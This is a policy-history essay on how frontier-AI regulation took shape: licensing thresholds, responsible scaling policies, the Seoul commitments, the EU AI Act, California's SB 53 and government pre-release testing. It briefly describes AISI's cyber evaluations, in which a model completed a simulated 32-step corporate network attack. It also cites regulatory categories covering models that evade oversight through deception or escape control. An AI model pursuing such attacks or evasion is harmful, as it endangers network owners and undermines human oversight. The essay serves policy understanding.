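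He did not invent licensing. Anderljung and colleagues compared it with the rules for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a company needs the government's permission before it does something risky. They also found precedents for licensing development, not just release. In the US, anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

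Other people had also thought of requiring approval for AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll, taken well before Altman's testimony, in which 52 percent of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. They also quote Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, who called for a licensing regime that would restrict models "above a certain size with a certain level of capability". Altman publicized the idea and gave it the support of a leading developer, but there is little reason to think he originated it.

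Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than Altman. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They did not think any model then available met that description, and they worried that acting too early would lock in bad rules.

They had no firm recommendation about where to set the threshold. One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. They liked this option partly because computation is expensive, so any developer who crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply. This is evidence against the suspicion that they designed the threshold to burden small competitors.

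That may not stay true, though. Training becomes about three times as efficient every year, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by techtrenches.dev. At that rate, abilities that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one year would need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later. If the rule is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall too, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a formula could lower it. A falling threshold reaches smaller and smaller developers, and techtrenches.dev argues that the largest companies would have every incentive to let that happen.

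It therefore matters who sets the threshold after the first year. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" and keep the definition up to date. According to techtrenches.dev, he wanted independent experts rather than company executives on its board. He also expected most of its money to come from industry, and its first tests to be developed in consultation with the companies.

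### Responsible scaling policies

The safety framework has the clearest origin of these concepts because the company that published the first one said where it got the idea.

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September. The policy sets out AI safety levels, each with its own capability threshold and precautions. A model reaches the third level, for example, if it substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it achieves a 50 percent success rate on tasks that test for early signs of an ability to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities were about to advance beyond its precautions.

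In the post that launched the policy, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. A week later, ARC Evals published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023), which credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. Companies seldom give away credit for an idea that reflects well on them, so Anthropic's acknowledgement is good evidence that the framework originated with ARC Evals.

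Anthropic contributed the system of levels. Amodei (2023) said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that he had devised the levels himself and had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months. The thresholds were partly joint work, since Anthropic developed the tests for self-replication in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

Amodei's levels were themselves modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, which tell laboratories what precautions to take with different pathogens. Anthropic admitted that the comparison was loose. The highest biosafety levels apply to existing pathogens, but the higher AI safety levels apply to systems that nobody has built, so Anthropic defined only the first three and promised to write the fourth before it trained a model at the third. Anthropic also wrote its own levels and its board approved them, whereas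 the government wrote the biosafety levels, a difference Anthropic did not dwell on.

Governments may also have influenced the policy. Anthropic wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of both ARC Evals' framework and "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. The statement is vague, and a company has reasons to flatter governments. But if it is true, developers and governments were influencing each other from the start.

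It is less clear whether anyone designed these policies with regulators in mind. METR says they were a first step for developers to take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". However, METR revised the paragraph containing this statement in late October 2023, after readers worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation. In the same document, METR describes the policies as a testbed for future rules and hopes that the companies' practices, and the people who implemented them, will become valuable to regulators. It also mentions that a California state senator and the UK's technology secretary had already discussed responsible scaling.

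Six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, Amodei told the governments at Bletchley Park that such policies were a "prototype" for regulation. He said governments should take the best parts of each company's policy rather than write Anthropic's version into law. Even so, officials would start from documents that companies had written. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the approach.

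ARC Evals (now METR) had also designed the idea to be easy to agree with. It wrote that the idea should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to those who think it is too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. This broad appeal may explain the idea's spread better than any theory about who invented it. But the argument depends on accurate tests, as METR acknowledged, and it leaves out people whose worries about AI have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

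### Companies, nonprofits or one circle?

One reading of this record is that developers named the category and set its boundaries. Most authors on the paper about testing were company staff, and OpenAI's chief executive called for licences above a threshold. The authorship of *Frontier AI Regulation* also supports this reading, although 13 of its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Of the other 11, seven worked only for companies (if Cohere's research lab counts as one), one combined university posts with OpenAI, one did the work as an OpenAI contractor, and two were at a law firm. But the paper credits just three people with leading roles that included the writing and research, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were at OpenAI.

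On the other reading, academics and nonprofits produced the ideas, philanthropists paid for them, and companies adopted them. The history of responsible scaling policies fits this reading best. *Frontier AI Regulation* also fits, because most of its authors worked outside the companies and its third leading writer, Markus Anderljung, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit.

The papers' funding is harder to trace than their writers' employers, because the acknowledgements in both name individuals but no funders. Anderljung and colleagues thank Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser for comments, and METR thanks Karnofsky for help with "framing and language". At the time, both men worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was one of the largest funders of nonprofit research on AI risk.

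Companies and nonprofits were barely separate groups in 2023, although both readings assume they were. Seven people co-wrote both papers. Allan Dafoe, the last author of the paper on testing, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI before he joined DeepMind. Christiano worked at OpenAI before he started the Alignment Research Center. Counting authors by their 2023 employer therefore doesn't show where they formed their views.

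So the first proposition is true as section one stated it, because that wording included people close to the companies. It is much less convincing if "industry" means the companies alone. Researchers who already feared advanced AI may even have influenced the companies that hired them more than the companies influenced them. Concern about catastrophe also extended beyond a few firms. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36 percent of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

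For an official, the overlap is probably a bigger problem than the companies' share of the credit. A minister who checked a developer's advice with a think tank and an academic might have heard the same view from both. That would look like independent confirmation, but the three might have written the paper together.

| Concept | Early influential statement | Authors' affiliations | Older analogue |
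|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI as a category for regulation | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023, after a looser definition by Shevlane and colleagues in May | 7 of 24 at companies only, 2 others with OpenAI ties, 2 at a law firm, 13 elsewhere | No close one; many earlier AI proposals sorted systems by use |
| Compulsory capability threshold | Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | OpenAI | Licences in aviation, drug manufacturing, power generation and banking |
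| Pre-deployment evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023, after earlier tests by ARC Evals | 13 of 21 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, 8 elsewhere | Safety testing of food, drugs, airliners and cars |
| Safety framework | Anthropic and METR, September 2023 | An AI company, and a nonprofit that it credits with the idea | US biosafety levels |

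## How did these concepts enter government policy and law?

Officials adopted the developers' concepts quickly. The British government put a version of the safety framework into an official document 38 days after Anthropic's policy took effect. Governments took up the frontier category and the safety framework but not licensing, and they added penalties and reporting duties when they later turned voluntary promises into law.

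### Britain's taskforce and summit

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to help the country build and adopt advanced AI safely. Over the next few months, Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper and four developers announced the Frontier Model Forum. By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and made its main job assessing the risks of the most advanced models.

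The new name came with a narrower purpose. The original plan had included building national capability, which is a structural remedy because it is a form of public provision. The change is only weak evidence of displacement, because the government kept funding public computing for AI research through other programmes.

On 27 October the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine voluntary practices for developers. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a lightly renamed version of Anthropic's policy. Officials also listed practices that have little to do with dangerous capabilities, such as labelling AI-generated material and checking training data.

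The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November, backed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. It gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for making their systems safe, including by testing them. It also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness. Its signatories defined the frontier much as the companies did, but also included narrow AI systems that could cause comparable harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out.

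### The American executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the declaration. Its definition of "dual-use foundation models" is the clearest sign of borrowing in any of these texts. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples of dangerous capabilities, including evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order gave three, including evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. The order's other two examples, unconventional weapons and cyberattacks, were also in the white paper, but the order left out the remaining one, personalised disinformation.

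They also chose 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an interim compute threshold, an option Anderljung and colleagues had favoured, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The US government, like the governments at Bletchley, had therefore included some narrow tools, which the white paper excluded. Officials who had simply absorbed the developers' view of the problem would have had little reason to do so.

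The binding part of the order required developers above the threshold to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers did not need permission to train or release anything. Altman had asked the Senate for licences five months earlier, but neither the order nor the later laws in Europe and the American states introduced them. This counts against the idea that developers used frontier rules to keep out rivals, because a licence would have been the strongest barrier available.

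Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), he ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release in June 2026, apparently because of the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. His administration had strong political reasons to avoid its predecessor's approach, so the fact that it revived part of that approach suggests it was responding at least partly to events.

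### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published one. The signatories also included Meta, Amazon, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, so the summit turned the practice of a few developers into an international norm. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

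AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its definition of frontier AI is nearly identical to the one the British government used for the Bletchley summit. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risk, to explain how it had chosen them, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could revise their approach if they publicly explained why.

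According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons. Their ministerial statement, as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, acknowledges a role for governments in identifying thresholds, "in partnership with" companies, civil society and academics. But Tech Monitor reported that nobody at Seoul agreed on a common and precise definition. The companies had a deadline for writing their own definitions, so those were likely to become the ones used in practice.

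### The EU's category of systemic risk

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no category for frontier models. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, a phrase also used in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure.

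Besides changing the number, EU legislators let the Commission add models to the category partly because of their reach, for example if many businesses use them. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which makes it much broader than weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that no company had offered a government in its safety framework.

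The safety framework entered EU law indirectly, through a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission received in July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must write a framework that sets out tiers of risk and what they will do at each. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these come from the developers' vocabulary. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but with more discretion. The experts therefore narrowed a definition of systemic risk that legislators had broadened.

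### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the US and notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups and no AI companies as the bill's sources.

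Legislators openly acknowledged that the law's central idea came from industry. In the findings at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they credit the major developers with voluntarily establishing safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but add that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Because legislators knowingly adopted an industry practice and gave a reason for making it compulsory, it is hard to describe this as unconscious absorption of the industry's ideas.

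The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. From 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether the definitions still fit the technology, which can help the state notice when the compute threshold is out of date.

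A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### One threshold in three documents

One concept changed considerably across these texts. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached the third safety level if it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". This criterion concerned what the model could do, and Anthropic could test it, at least roughly.

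At Seoul the threshold became the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording does not specify who decides, but the rest of the text gives the decision to the company, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government. The commitments also let a company define its thresholds by safeguards, estimates of risk or the setting in which people use the model. Under the 2023 policy, a strong test result was enough to trigger precautions. Under the Seoul text, a company with the same result can conclude that the model is still below the threshold because it judges its safeguards to be good enough. Outsiders will find that judgement harder to check than a test score.

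SB 53 returns to capabilities by requiring developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The state defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with an unconventional weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The law excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, which resembles Anthropic's earlier comparison of its models with textbooks.

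| | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold measures | Added risk of misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Severe risk, after safeguards | Capabilities that could cause a catastrophe |
| Who sets it | Anthropic | Each company, with outside input | Each large developer, using the state's definition of catastrophe |
| What follows from crossing it | Precautions first, with a pause if they are not ready | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Whatever the developer's framework provides |

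The specific figures in California's SB 53 describe the size of a disaster, and no test can show that a model will contribute to 51 deaths. The law leaves it to the developer to turn the definition into something a laboratory can measure, such as how much a model helps a novice follow a weapons protocol, and to decide which results are alarming.

The law also sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. The developer decides what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and the state can enforce that decision.

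### A duty that the company can rewrite

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need approval for the change, and the law sets no minimum level of protection for the new version.

Anthropic made a change of this kind soon after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. On 24 February, it introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If that policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, its legal duty would have been weaker in March than in January, without a vote by legislators.

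In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So California could probably never have enforced the policy's pledge to pause. This offers little reassurance, because a developer can keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law covers, or put them in and remove them later.

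The law may even encourage companies to promise less or write vaguely, because that is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. Before 2026, a company that broke its own policy risked embarrassment. Now a company that breaks its legal framework also risks a penalty. There is no evidence that this incentive explains Anthropic's decision.

There is still a good case for this arrangement. In 2025 no legislature knew enough to write reliable thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and a bad threshold is hard to remove from a statute. The arrangement also protects the public in ways that voluntary frameworks did not. Developers that lag behind good practice now have to publish a framework, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, so a company can't legally publish an impressive policy and secretly ignore it.

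The defence works best while developers compete to look responsible, because a weaker framework then puts them at a disadvantage. If they compete mainly on speed, publication will show that standards are falling but will not stop the decline.

### What legislators added

The most important additions in SB 53 cover safety incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including ones the public may not know about. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent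 of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and trivial for the largest developers.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, so the state will learn more than the public does.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out that, like California's bills, it applies only to large frontier developers. They must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a state standard that a court could have applied regardless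 of the developer's own policy. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits in addition to the plans and incident reports that other states require, according to Crowell & Moring. They add that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. This fills a gap in SB 53, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

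Companies had not promised these additions, but people in the developers' circle had already proposed similar ideas. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested compulsory outside audits in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues had wanted developers to report to a regulator. Legislators were often requiring what company researchers had recommended but their employers had not volunteered. The white papers therefore gave officials some material to use against the companies as well as for them.

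### The White House accord

The federal government took a lighter approach in 2026. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). As the headline indicates, the rules stayed private and smaller developers objected. Critics of capture worry about this kind of closed discussion with the largest companies, whatever the rules contained.

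On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

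The accord names familiar dangers: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they should not enter. But the four layers include no capability thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, so the accord is weaker in that respect than what companies had signed at Seoul two years earlier. Its auditing provisions are stronger than those in SB 53, at least on paper.

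Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares the accord's structure to ordinary risk management in banks and public companies. It sees some merit in this approach, since a duty to have working controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. But it faults the accord for having no penalties, putting no agency in charge, setting no standards for auditors' independence, and not requiring anyone to publish the audits. The SEC's 2004 bargain with the investment banks at least gave the agency powers it could have used.

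The administration presented this as a choice. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Yet some officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that firms could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". Officials themselves had adopted Stigler's theory, which gave them an argument for lighter rules.

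Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum, an industry body that published an early definition of a frontier model, will therefore help decide what its members' promises to the president mean in practice.

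### The argument over federal law

The accord states that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". The White House accepts frontier AI as a category but has been less receptive when states have tried to write laws based on it. Utah's HB 286, written by a Republican, used California's compute and revenue thresholds and would have required public safety plans. The administration called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

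The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer of 2026 that also uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline of a revised version on 19 November that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats had just won majorities in Congress, which improved that version's prospects, although Trump could still veto it.

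The bill would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). California and New York leave that decision to the developer. In early December 2026 the bill was still before Congress, and no federal law required a developer to have a safety framework.

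## Why did testing models before release become the standard government response?

Governments have carried out pre-release testing themselves more often than any other part of the frontier approach. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and neither Britain nor the United States adopted licences, but officials in both countries now examine unreleased models. The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

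### How a government test works

Neither government can force a company to hand over a model, so a test starts with an agreement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the American centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 the centre added Google, Microsoft, and xAI, after renegotiating the older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and allow some of it to be done in classified facilities.

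The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may differ from the one customers will get. NIST says developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model might refuse to write code for breaking into a computer, but a refusal doesn't show whether it could. Without the safeguards, testers can measure that ability. The result may overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the model, though not what someone who stole a copy could do.

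The time allowed for testing depends on bargaining. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The final figure is much closer to what those officials wanted. Ordinary lobbying explains this outcome without a theory of shared culture.

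The tests are sets of tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of task that the institute gave to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In one kind, called capture-the-flag, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

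These tasks test skills one at a time, but a real attack links many together, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

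Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18, so most of its lead came from the three complete attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to say how reliable the model is. With three successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. But a single success was enough to show that a model could complete the whole attack, which was the most important finding for policy.

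The test could have understated the model's ability, since performance was still improving at the token limit and an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better. It could also have overstated that ability, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

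The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A later version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and AISI began building harder tests with active defences.

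After a test, AISI reports what it found. Its public account of Mythos Preview gives scores, limitations and advice for organisations that need to protect their networks. In that account, AISI doesn't say how long it had the model or which safeguards Anthropic had removed, and it makes no recommendation about release, which was Anthropic's decision. When the British government set up AISI, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

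### Two institutes and four changes of name

Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had yet to provide access. By November 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

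In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Biden administration had announced an American AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration told CAISI to emphasise cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The latter is an odd task for a body that is supposed to judge that technology impartially.

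Both governments therefore narrowed testing to harms that already worried security officials. Developers' papers had emphasised the same harms, but a change of government is a simpler explanation for the American narrowing. British ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington, or thought other bodies were better placed to deal with bias.

By autumn 2026 the American centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term is even more flattering to developers than "frontier AI", and here the president imposed it on the officials who test the models.

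CAISI is a weak agency. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

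Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre prominence and money. If the critics are right, this influence would be cruder than cultural capture, because someone above the testers could change their conclusions even if the testers themselves remained independent-minded.

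The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, now makes some of the most important testing decisions. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA's director the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for this testing, but did not disclose the document or the measures it uses. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

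Keeping a hacking test secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train models on the questions, which would make the scores worthless, and a detailed test could help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, so that other experts can check the test without making it public.

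Private companies also write some of the government's tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first product of its partnership with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions cover chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that Scale kept them private so models couldn't learn the answers. Keeping the questions private doesn't make Scale independent of AI developers. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

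### What the law lets governments do

Britain has given AISI no statutory powers. If a company declines to hand over a model, AISI can complain or test the public version after release. The American position is similar. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

The European Union has more power, though it too lets developers release models without prior approval. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the AI Act's compute threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access to the model through a software interface or its source code. It can fine a developer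 that refuses.

These powers are mainly a backstop, since the developer normally tests its own model and reports the results. The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents are inadequate, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three, but Britain's institute probably has more practical experience of testing the newest models, through cooperation that a developer can end.

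### Why governments chose testing

Testing gives officials a result they can understand and compare across models, such as a model taking over a simulated network in three attempts out of ten. Harm from a hiring tool is harder to summarise this way because it depends on who applies, what the employer does with the scores and whether anyone challenges them.

Testing models before release also needs little legislation. Britain had a testing institute about seven months after announcing its taskforce, without passing a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and then had to wait more than five years to use its powers over general-purpose models. A government that expected dangerous models within a year or two had good reason to choose a measure it could start immediately.

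The best argument on the merits for testing models before release is that some harms, such as a pandemic, can't be undone. Release can also be irreversible, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy. The argument is weaker for models that run only on the developer's computers, since the developer can withdraw them if problems appear. Even then, someone could do serious damage before the model is withdrawn.

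These reasons don't depend on trusting developers, and they persuaded people outside the industry. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body set up by the Nuffield Foundation, argued that governments should learn from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, and that developers should show their models are safe before putting them on the market. The institute often criticises the industry, so its support suggests that testing before release was not just an industry idea that officials had absorbed.

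The timing of Trump's order also suggests that officials were responding to evidence. His administration had taken a hands-off approach until "the Mythos scare", as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls it. He signed the order less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Still, the evidence officials received was skewed toward risks that governments already tested for, so they could respond sensibly to every result while neglecting problems that nobody measured. AISI had been building cyber tests since 2023, so a jump in hacking ability showed up immediately in the scores. No government had a comparable test for a gradual loss of skills among workers or for growing dependence on a few suppliers, so even a large change in either would have caused less alarm.

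### What testing before release misses

The first weakness of voluntary testing is that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. A developer that dislikes an institute's report can give it less time with the next model, or none. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a report for this reason, and its account of Mythos Preview was alarming. But potential customers could also learn from that account that Anthropic had the most capable model AISI had tested, so the case doesn't show how a developer would react to a merely embarrassing finding.

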